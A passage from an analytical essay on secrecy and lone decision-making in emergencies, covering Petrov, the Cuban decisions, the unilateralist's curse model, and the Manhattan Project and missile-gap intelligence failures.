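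The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably overstated. Several levels of command stood above him, and Soviet plans at the time relied mainly on retaliating after American warheads had landed. Analysts at Chatham House, a London research institute, describe a more modest danger, that a confirmed alarm could have led to a preliminary command preparing the forces for a launch order. He still made a good decision at a time of high tension. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism of 1979 to the low tension at that time.

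In each of these cases, officers used the few minutes they had to compare the alarm with a separate source of information or with what they expected a real attack to look like. This supports Scarry, since engineers had built the second set of sensors years earlier. But every one of these alarms was false, so the record can't show how well sceptical officers would recognise a true one. Hart and Goldwater ask whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false data, and whether checklists can cover every scenario. Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an enemy who started with five missiles.

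The deadline for deciding whether to launch was partly a choice. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued against a plan to launch American missiles quickly on electronic warning of an attack. He wrote that the sensors were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway. Launching quickly would therefore have gained little, and doing so by mistake would have started the war. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to decide before it, so spending on submarines also gives its leaders more time to deliberate.

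### What haste does to judgement

Petrov told the BBC that his side was lucky he was on duty that night, because his colleagues had learned to obey orders. Experiments are a better guide to what most people do under time pressure, though their stakes are far lower.

In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) gave about forty medical residents eight written cases to diagnose. They told some of the residents, chosen at random, that they were falling behind schedule. On a scale from 0 to 1, these residents had an average accuracy of 0.33, compared with 0.51 for the others. A message about the schedule was enough to make the residents substantially less accurate, which suggests that a leader who keeps announcing a deadline may damage the advice he gets.

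But more time doesn't always help. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman and colleagues told some residents to diagnose cases quickly and others to be careful and reflective. The second group took longer, but both groups got about 45 per cent of diagnoses right. None of the residents could order another test, so the extra seconds brought no new information. Under the delay rule, a review that leaves the chance of a mistake unchanged isn't worth any risk.

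Haste may also change how people take risks. Kirchler and colleagues (2017) had more than 1,700 people make financial choices, some within seven seconds and others only after a wait. They reported in *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking* that time pressure made people take more risks to avoid losses. This is a little worrying because someone who claims an existential emergency is asking others to decide about losses, but gambling with small sums is very different from starting a war.

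Studies of whether haste makes people more or less selfish can easily mislead. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 repetitions of an experiment that had found people gave more to a common pot when they had to decide within ten seconds. Among those who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group gave 10.4 percentage points more than people who had to wait. But about two-thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline. When the researchers counted everyone, the hurried group gave 0.4 points less, which is practically no difference. The people who managed to decide in time were probably more generous to begin with.

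### Two secret decisions about Cuba

Political leaders usually have days or weeks to deliberate, and advisers to help them. President Kennedy made two secret decisions about Cuba within eighteen months, and the second went much better than the first.

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Within three days, Castro's forces had killed more than a hundred and captured most of the rest. President Kennedy had had almost three months to consider the plan. The CIA told him that time was short because Castro would soon have Soviet jets, the rainy season was coming and Guatemala wanted the exiles out of its training camps. When Kennedy rejected the first landing site as too conspicuous, the planners produced a new plan within days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had given the original plan a "fair" chance of success, without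 giving a number. The general who wrote their assessment later explained that he had meant about 30 per cent.

The Bay of Pigs planners kept the invasion secret from CIA analysts, who might have told them how secure Castro was. Castro knew about the preparations anyway, since the *New York Times* reported on the exiles' training ten days before the landing. By April, secrecy mainly excluded people who could have found the plan's faults, and the officials judging the plan were largely those who had designed it.

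The psychologist Irving Janis began *Groupthink* with a question Kennedy asked afterwards: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis ruled out stupidity, noting that the advisers included some of the most talented people ever to serve in an American government. He blamed the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement over critical judgement, which he called groupthink.

The records that have come out since only partly fit this account of a group that agreed too easily. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at a meeting with Kennedy, and the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger opposed it in writing. In *Ships in the Night* (1995), the historian Piero Gleijeses argues that the CIA and the White House misunderstood each other. The CIA's planners assumed that Kennedy would send in American troops if the landing was about to fail, while Kennedy's staff assumed that the exiles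 could escape to the mountains, which were about eighty miles away across a swamp.

Groupthink is well known, but there has been little empirical research on it, and *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* asks why. Beckner, in *Decision-Making during Crisis*, compares the two Cuban decisions with Vietnam and finds that decision-making was worse where there was more groupthink. But an analyst who already knows how the three cases ended may see symptoms of groupthink where she expects them.

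On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. He told a small circle of advisers and concealed the discovery from the public, from Congress and from the Soviet foreign minister, whom he met two days later. His secret tape recordings show that on the first day he and most of the group expected to bomb the missile sites. Over the following days George Ball, a State Department official, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued for a naval blockade, and on 21 October an air force general admitted that bombing might not destroy every missile. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, which left him free to bomb later. That December he said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act on the first day.

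Secrecy had given Kennedy six days to deliberate. If the news had broken on 16 October, he would probably have faced loud demands for an immediate attack. When he told congressional leaders a few hours before his speech, several wanted to invade, including Fulbright, who had opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion. Their reaction is a weak reason to keep legislators out, because they had known for only about an hour, and Kennedy had also wanted to bomb at that stage.

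Delay was risky during the Cuban missile crisis because Soviet crews were preparing the missiles for launch while the Americans talked, and Kennedy's generals wanted to strike first for that reason. But the chance of a mistake was larger than Kennedy or his advisers knew. Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion, and they had several times as many troops as the CIA estimated.

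Participants' accounts make the discussion sound wiser than it was. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, presented himself in his memoir as a steady opponent of attack, but the historian Sheldon Stern, who studied the tapes for *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012), found that he repeatedly pressed for tougher action. Still, the group included people with no plan to defend, such as Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, and it compared several options, whereas the advisers in 1961 had mostly debated whether to approve a single plan.

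The secrecy of that first week was also needed only briefly, and Kennedy ended it himself on the seventh day. He was less open about how the crisis ended. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The few officials who knew hid the promise for years, long after the need for time to deliberate had passed.

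## Why do well-meaning people acting alone act too often?

Kennedy gave up the idea of bombing Cuba after six days of argument with people who disagreed with him. Someone who acts alone doesn't get that kind of correction. If several people could each take the same step alone, it will happen as soon as one of them wrongly decides it is a good idea.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. They imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each nation studies the question separately and wants what is best for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the Earth cools by almost one degree.

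### The most optimistic person decides

Suppose that N people can each carry out a measure whose true value to everyone is V. Nobody knows V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of the other people's errors, and each person acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is smaller than x. If the measure is harmful, so that V is negative, one person avoids the mistake with probability F(−V), and all N avoid it with probability F(−V)ᴺ. The chance that somebody acts is therefore:

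1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four people, 58 per cent with five, and 82 per cent with ten.

Everyone in this model is unselfish and unbiased, since their errors average out at zero. As the group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the true value, but its highest estimate gets further above it. The highest of five estimates is on average about 1.16 too high, so a measure worth −1 looks slightly beneficial to the most optimistic person, who then decides for everyone. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

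Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one to do it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Finding a partner helps less than one might expect. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on behalf of possibly conscious AI systems, notes that the problem remains when any two members of a large group can act together. If ten people each have a 16 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful plan for a good one, there is still about a 49 per cent chance that at least two of them will. A conspirator who finds one ally among ten colleagues has therefore learned little about whether the plan is good.

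### The lone veto

Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides (Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*). Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, can block a resolution alone. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would hinder peace talks. The other fourteen members supported the resolution, so if the United States' reason was sincere, its view of the common good overrode everyone else's.

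The model gives the following chances of error for five people, when a harmful measure is worth −1 and a good one is worth +1:

| Rule | Chance of taking the harmful measure | Chance of missing the good one |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

People who say that ordinary procedures would fail in an emergency are sometimes thinking of a rule that lets any one person veto action, and their complaint about that rule is fair. But a majority vote solves the problem much better than letting anyone act alone. Someone who blames a single veto should be able to show that most of the others agree with him.

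The table gives the same weight to taking a harmful measure and missing a good one. If the harmful measure would end civilisation and the good one would only be useful, a veto may be justified even if it sometimes blocks good measures. The case for a veto is less clear if missing the good measure would also be a catastrophe, as people who invoke an emergency believe.

### The principle of conformity

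Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act or to veto alone, until the group as a whole can expect to do neither too often. They call this the principle of conformity. It still allows some people to act alone. People can follow it in three ways, and secrecy interferes with all of them to different degrees.

The most obvious way to make such mistakes less likely is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. In the essay on advocacy groups, ten hypothetical groups are each wrong in 10 per cent of difficult cases. If reviews by insiders and outsiders reduced this to 3 per cent, the chance that none of them would make the mistake would rise from about 35 to 74 per cent.

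Secrecy prevents most of this. People can't compare notes with others they don't know exist. Sometimes the discussion itself would do the damage. If scientists accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air and were deciding whether to publish, they couldn't ask every virologist in the world without in effect publishing it. They could ask a few they trust, but those few may share their outlook.

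People who can't confer can still adjust their own estimates of a measure's value. One person's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, and those who hold back probably had lower estimates. Each person should therefore judge the measure as if he knew his own estimate was the highest, which means acting only when it is well above zero.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold as 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. They assume that the values of possible measures are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so that good and bad measures are equally common, and that errors in people's estimates are independent and follow the same distribution. They also assume that everyone knows all this, how many people could act, and that the others are using the same threshold. A threshold of 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four people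 takes a measure worth −1 from 50 to about 9 per cent. If the measure is worth +1, at least one of them still takes it about 94 per cent of the time.

Secrecy interferes less with this approach, because a person can raise his threshold without telling anyone. But he has to guess how many others could act. Joseph Rotblat did this in 1939, when he correctly assumed that other physicists were doing the same uranium experiments. Deep secrets make this guess much harder. If four people each believe they are the only one who could act, all of them will use a threshold of zero, and the chance of a mistake will be 50 per cent again.

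The remaining way is to keep one's own opinion but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or to the group would work. They consider letting the tallest person decide, which would work fairly well in the model, but people would never adopt it. They instead suggest following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or acting only if a majority would probably approve.

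In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the risks together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. They could decide as a group because they knew roughly who was working in the field and could talk about the danger openly. Laboratories working in secret could not have joined the moratorium or trusted one another to observe it.

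Someone acting in secret can only guess how others would vote, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. He must also decide whose votes to count. If he counts only people able to act, a few may approve something that millions of affected people would reject. That group may also favour action, since people who thought the measure was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. But outsiders may be unable to judge a dangerous discovery without learning what it is.

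Existing laws avoid some of these difficulties, but they work less well across borders. If every scientist obeys his own government, the most permissive government effectively decides whether the research goes ahead.

### Do people adjust?

Perfectly rational people would partly correct for the curse without any principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes this point using a theory of jury voting by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Suppose five scientists are each deciding whether to publish a discovery that is equally likely to be useful or harmful. Each one's impression is right 75 per cent of the time. If they all followed their impressions, a harmful discovery would be published 76 per cent of the time.

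But when a scientist has a favourable impression, her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they are following their own impressions, their silence means that all four are unfavourable, and the chance that the paper is useful is then 1 in 28. So she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody ever writes. The others' silence then tells her nothing, so she should trust her own impression after all.

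The solution is for each of them to act on a favourable impression only some of the time, about 43 per cent in this example. Armstrong proved that when identical people can't communicate, none of them can do better by departing alone from the best strategy they can share. Even with this strategy, a harmful paper appears 43 per cent of the time and a useful one fails to appear 14 per cent of the time. A majority vote would reduce both figures to about 10 per cent.

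Real people don't adjust enough, according to *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could trigger an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

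In one game that Baldava describes in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation, a group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Only one box contains a reward. Each player privately receives a hint and learns how reliable it is. In a large group, a player should insist on box B only if the hint is almost certainly right, because someone else is quite likely to receive a strong but misleading one.

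Lewis and colleagues found that participants often triggered an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. In Baldava's simulation, which uses his own approximations to the published data, players act once a hint is about 76 per cent reliable in a group of five and 77 per cent reliable in a group of fifty. The best thresholds would be about 83 per cent for the group of five and 97 per cent for the group of fifty.

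But participants also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back even when acting looked worthwhile. This reluctance usually didn't stop them from acting too often. It helped most when only a few people could trigger the event and they knew the stakes were high.

This is mildly reassuring about emergencies, since only a few people can order a war or release a new organism. But scenarios and games with small prizes are weak evidence about such decisions. Secrecy may also weaken the restraint that Lewis and colleagues observed, because someone who expects nobody to find out has less reason to fear blame. Someone who believes a catastrophe is close may instead fear being blamed for doing nothing.

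People can learn to do better with practice. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms in federal auctions adjusted well for the winner's curse. But those firms bid repeatedly and could see what their mistakes had cost them, and hardly anyone gets that kind of practice with existential emergencies.

### Shared mistakes and single authorities

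In the model, people make independent mistakes, but officials who have read the same intelligence report will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of five people had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them would take the measure worth −1 would fall from 58 to about 41 per cent. If their errors were identical, it would be 16 per cent, the same as for one person.

Shared mistakes also make the remedies less useful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between voters' errors. But if everyone has relied on one mistaken source, a unanimous vote is little better evidence than a single opinion. A leader who says that all his advisers agree should be able to say how many of them reached that view from separate evidence. And if everyone overestimates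 the danger, a person will act too often even when no one else is able to act, so the curse is not the cause.

When only one person can act, N is 1 and the curse disappears, so it gives a president with sole authority to order an attack no reason to raise his threshold for acting. He will still make more mistakes than a majority vote would. He may also be wrong about N, since the only person in one country who can order a measure may be one of several in the world.

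N can also grow over time, because a government can reconsider an irreversible measure that its predecessors rejected. If five successive governments each made an independent estimate of a measure worth −1, the chance that at least one would take it would again be 58 per cent. Real governments inherit files and advisers, so their mistakes are less independent. A decision to wait is therefore less secure than it looks unless something makes it harder to reopen.

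### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

The curse also makes secrets hard to keep, because anyone who knows one can reveal it. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and prepared to publish the design. Its staff believed that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that challenging this was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb. A court blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information.

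Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine was wrong. Its staff had a serious argument about accountability, but they were deciding for everyone such a bomb might kill. Good reasons for opposing official secrecy don't make a particular disclosure safe, and the staff had no better way than the officials of knowing whether they were the most optimistic of those who could have acted.

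Daniel Ellsberg's leak is a harder case for the principle of conformity. In 1971 Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave the *New York Times* most of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that showed successive governments had misled the public about the war. Bostrom and colleagues concede that most of the people cleared to read the papers presumably thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have stayed silent.

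They suggest that he could have imagined a wider vote that included the American public. This is reasonable, because the public had a strong claim to the information, but it makes the principle easy to evade. Anyone planning to act alone can imagine an electorate that would approve.

A better answer, from a reader's comment under a post on the subject, is that the model assumes everyone shares the same goal. Many of the people who could have leaked the papers had taken part in the policies the papers exposed, so their silence was weak evidence about whether leaking served the public interest. Other people could also judge Ellsberg's leak at once, unlike a secret operation. The newspaper's editors studied the papers for about three months before publishing anything, and Ellsberg faced trial until a judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct.

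Bostrom and colleagues admit that "it is not at all clear" that the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Perhaps people remember the dissidents' successes and forget their failures. Or perhaps scholars used to be too deferential, and the curse usefully offset this. If so, removing the curse might make things worse wherever that deference survives.

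The blogger Hornbein thinks it does survive. In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, he argues that people who act alone already face many obstacles, including tribal loyalty, lawsuits, prison and lost funding, and that a general principle of conformity would only add another. He also thinks the dangers of sharing weapons technology are already widely understood, and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. His examples of good unilateral action include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov.

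Hornbein is probably right about ordinary science and politics, where people can usually abandon a bad idea. But his examples don't fit the model well. The slaveholders who opposed Tubman didn't share her goals, so their disagreement wasn't evidence that she was mistaken. Petrov held back an alarm, which makes him closer to someone using a veto.

Another reader replied that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technologies can have effects that nobody can reverse. Someone else objected that every age could say the same. That objection is fair, but even if earlier ages were wrong to worry, a single new technology could still do irreversible harm, like the black ball in Bostrom's urn.

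Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions already deal with the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and society benefits from the few that succeed.

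Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies. His examples are leaded petrol, which spread in the 1920s when governments could do little to control pollution, and experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. He puts future AI in all three categories. The same worry applies to pivotal acts, which are single actions intended to stop every dangerous AI project.

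An existential emergency usually fits at least one of these categories. People who claim one also often want to bypass the regulators or legislators who would normally catch a mistake. The malaria researcher can safely be too optimistic because other people will test the drug before any patient takes it.

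## What happened when states built weapons in secret against a feared rival?

A government that builds a weapon in secret can go for years without anyone whose job is to find its mistakes, and the worst mistake may be about the enemy. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that American scientists twice raced desperately against a totalitarian rival that was not racing. In the 1940s they feared a German atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s a huge Soviet missile force. Belfield wrote the essay to warn people working on advanced AI, and he relies mainly on a history by Richard Rhodes and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Archives and declassified intelligence support most of his account but correct some of it.

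### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's story about the easily made bomb, tried to keep a real discovery secret. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933, soon after fleeing Germany, and kept the idea out of print for years. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, so he had good reason to think Germany was ahead. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

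Szilard was partly right. The German army started a uranium project in 1939, and for about two years scientists in Germany and the United States were at a similar stage. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941. On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German project and was assuming that German scientists were as good as his own. He also used the memo to argue for speeding up his work.

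By then the German authorities had decided against a crash programme. The army had concluded the previous winter that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard much the same from the physicists in June and mentioned it briefly to Hitler on the 23rd, the day after Compton's memo. Belfield gives three reasons for the decision. The work would take three or four years, other armaments needed the materials and workers, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. The first two reasons are well documented, but the third rests on Speer's memoirs. The Germans continued modest reactor research. They misjudged their rival too, but by underestimating it, since they thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

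The Allies found this out gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a source in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because Heisenberg was too easy to keep track of and there was no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he wrote that reports of German uranium supplies and early German interest "must be explained away before we can safely disregard" the danger. Hardly anything short of a German surrender could have met that standard. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was already describing the race to congressional leaders in the past tense.

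Groves also sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the Allied armies through Europe, search laboratories and question physicists. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told the team early on that Germany would probably need at least a decade to build a bomb. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers at Strasbourg that he later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. In his recollection, which appears in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he adds that Germany was far behind even on reactors. Groves kept looking until his team had captured the German scientists and their uranium in the spring.

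Fear of a German bomb was the main reason for the project, but the project's secrecy made it harder to find out whether that fear was justified. According to another page by the Nuclear Museum, security was so tight that nobody could tell military intelligence anything about atomic energy, so its analysts couldn't have interpreted signs of German progress.

### Who stayed, and who knew

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this four decades later and wasn't sure of the exact words, but Groves testified similarly in 1954, saying he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge of the project. When it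 became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. No other scientist is known to have resigned for that reason.

Rotblat wondered why the others stayed, since many had also joined because of Germany. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

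The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the dated conversations in it were invented, and the officer conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. The ban stopped other scientists at Los Alamos from hearing his argument that their work had lost its purpose, though it protected no technical secret.

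Szilard stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 he and about seventy other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use it unless Japan had rejected detailed, public surrender terms. Belfield writes that the secretary of state, James Byrnes, kept the petition from Truman. The surviving papers suggest it was more likely Groves, who received the petition through army channels in late July and held it until 1 August, when Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany. Truman apparently never saw it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

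Hardly anyone in Congress knew enough about the project to object. Officials hid its cost, about two billion dollars, in the army's budget, and Stimson briefed only a handful of congressional leaders. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the project's plants. Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman got his first full briefing in April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president.

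Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, were passing the bomb's design to Soviet agents. Stalin therefore knew about the project well before Truman did. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Belfield thinks the Soviets caught up within four years only because of this spying, but the historian David Holloway estimates that the spying saved them only a year or two.

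An informed Congress would probably have funded the atomic bomb in 1942, when the fear of Germany was reasonable. The lack of oversight mattered more from late 1944, when that fear no longer justified the project and nobody outside it could ask what the new reason was. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific organiser, had told the president in 1943 that the programme's emphasis would change if the target were Japan, and it did change, without any public debate.

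### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. At a meeting on 7 November, the Security Resources Panel, a group of experts, gave President Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually known as the Gaither Report. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting explains that the study grew out of a proposal for fallout shelters and that more than ninety people took part.

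The panel went well beyond shelters, warning that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. It also wrote that it had found no evidence since 1945 "to refute the conclusion" that Soviet intentions were expansionist. This put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted the threat, as Groves had done over Germany. But even an expansionist government could still decide not to build hundreds of missiles, as the Soviet leaders had.

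Eisenhower refused to publish the report, but its alarming conclusions soon leaked to the press. The U-2 spy plane photographs that made him more sceptical remained secret. In January 1960 his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, then faced hours of hostile questions from senators who suspected that the government had changed its counting method to get a better answer. Here officials with a lower and more accurate estimate couldn't show enough evidence to be believed, whereas Sagar's dilemma usually concerns officials who exaggerate a threat.

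Ellsberg came to share the alarm in the summer of 1958 at RAND, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. The secret estimates he read there predicted several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959. In passages that Belfield quotes, Ellsberg describes seventy-hour weeks and colleagues who felt they were literally saving the world. He and another young analyst declined to join the generous pension scheme because they didn't expect to live to collect. The analysts believed they understood the danger better than Congress, the public or even the president. "My clearances had been my undoing," Ellsberg wrote later. He meant that access to secret estimates had made him surer of a false claim and kept him working on the wrong problem for years.

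There was little evidence behind the estimates. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, Parkinson and Potter describe a panel of missile experts that met in August 1959. The panel had expected 20 to 30 new Soviet tests since its last meeting but learned of only 15, so it concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm none outside the test range at Tyuratam. A history published by the Department of Defense notes that this contradicted the official estimate then in force, which projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960.

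Analysts disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. A project of that size should have left signs. Air Force intelligence thought the missiles existed and the other agencies had failed to find them. It had its own long list of suspected sites, which it didn't share with the committee studying the question until the chairman, an Air Force colonel, demanded it.

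### Were there really four missiles?

Ellsberg recalled that a new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about forty American ones. Belfield dates this finding to an estimate of 7 June 1961. But in the declassified text, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 operational launchers.

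The agencies sharply reduced their estimate on 21 September, in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), but still put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The table compares their figures with the number Parkinson and Potter say the Soviets actually had.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
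|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | a few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | about 300 | about 550 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | no figure | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
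| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

Ellsberg had the right number of missiles but seems to have been wrong about the estimate. A fuller text of the September National Intelligence Estimate shows that the agencies were unsure about Plesetsk, where they thought there might be as few as two launchers, or four or more. The figure of four appears in a 1963 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, which describes the deployment of the first Soviet ICBM as "limited to four launchers at one complex". Ellsberg may have combined what he read in 1961 with what he learned later, or someone may have told him the number privately. His main point still holds. A force of 10 to 25 launchers could have destroyed American cities, but the agencies judged it only a limited threat to the bombers and missiles that would retaliate.

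Two new sources had changed their minds. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, after the Soviets shot down a U-2 that May. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the West, told the CIA and the British in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of mass-producing missiles when he had almost none. He had chosen to wait for a smaller missile that would be easier to deploy. Soviet secrecy made his bluff credible and helped persuade the United States to build the large force that he then had to match.

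The Air Force still dissented. In June its intelligence chief had cited extreme Soviet secrecy and large unphotographed areas to support his estimate of at least 120 Soviet launchers. In September he argued that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial missile force. On this reasoning almost any evidence would confirm the threat, since a failure to find missiles could be attributed to concealment and a bluff could be taken as a sign of strength. The Air Force also stood to gain most from a high estimate of Soviet forces, because it ran the American bombers and ICBMs. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had their own reasons to play down the threat, yet their estimate for mid-1961 was the most accurate.

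The discovery didn't stop the American build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. The government later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although the Air Force had wanted considerably more. Belfield thinks the false alarm brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. That claim seems too strong, because the Eisenhower administration had given ICBMs top priority by 1955, and the first one was ready in September 1959, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The alarm probably had more effect on how many missiles the United States built than on when it built the first.

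### Bombers and germs

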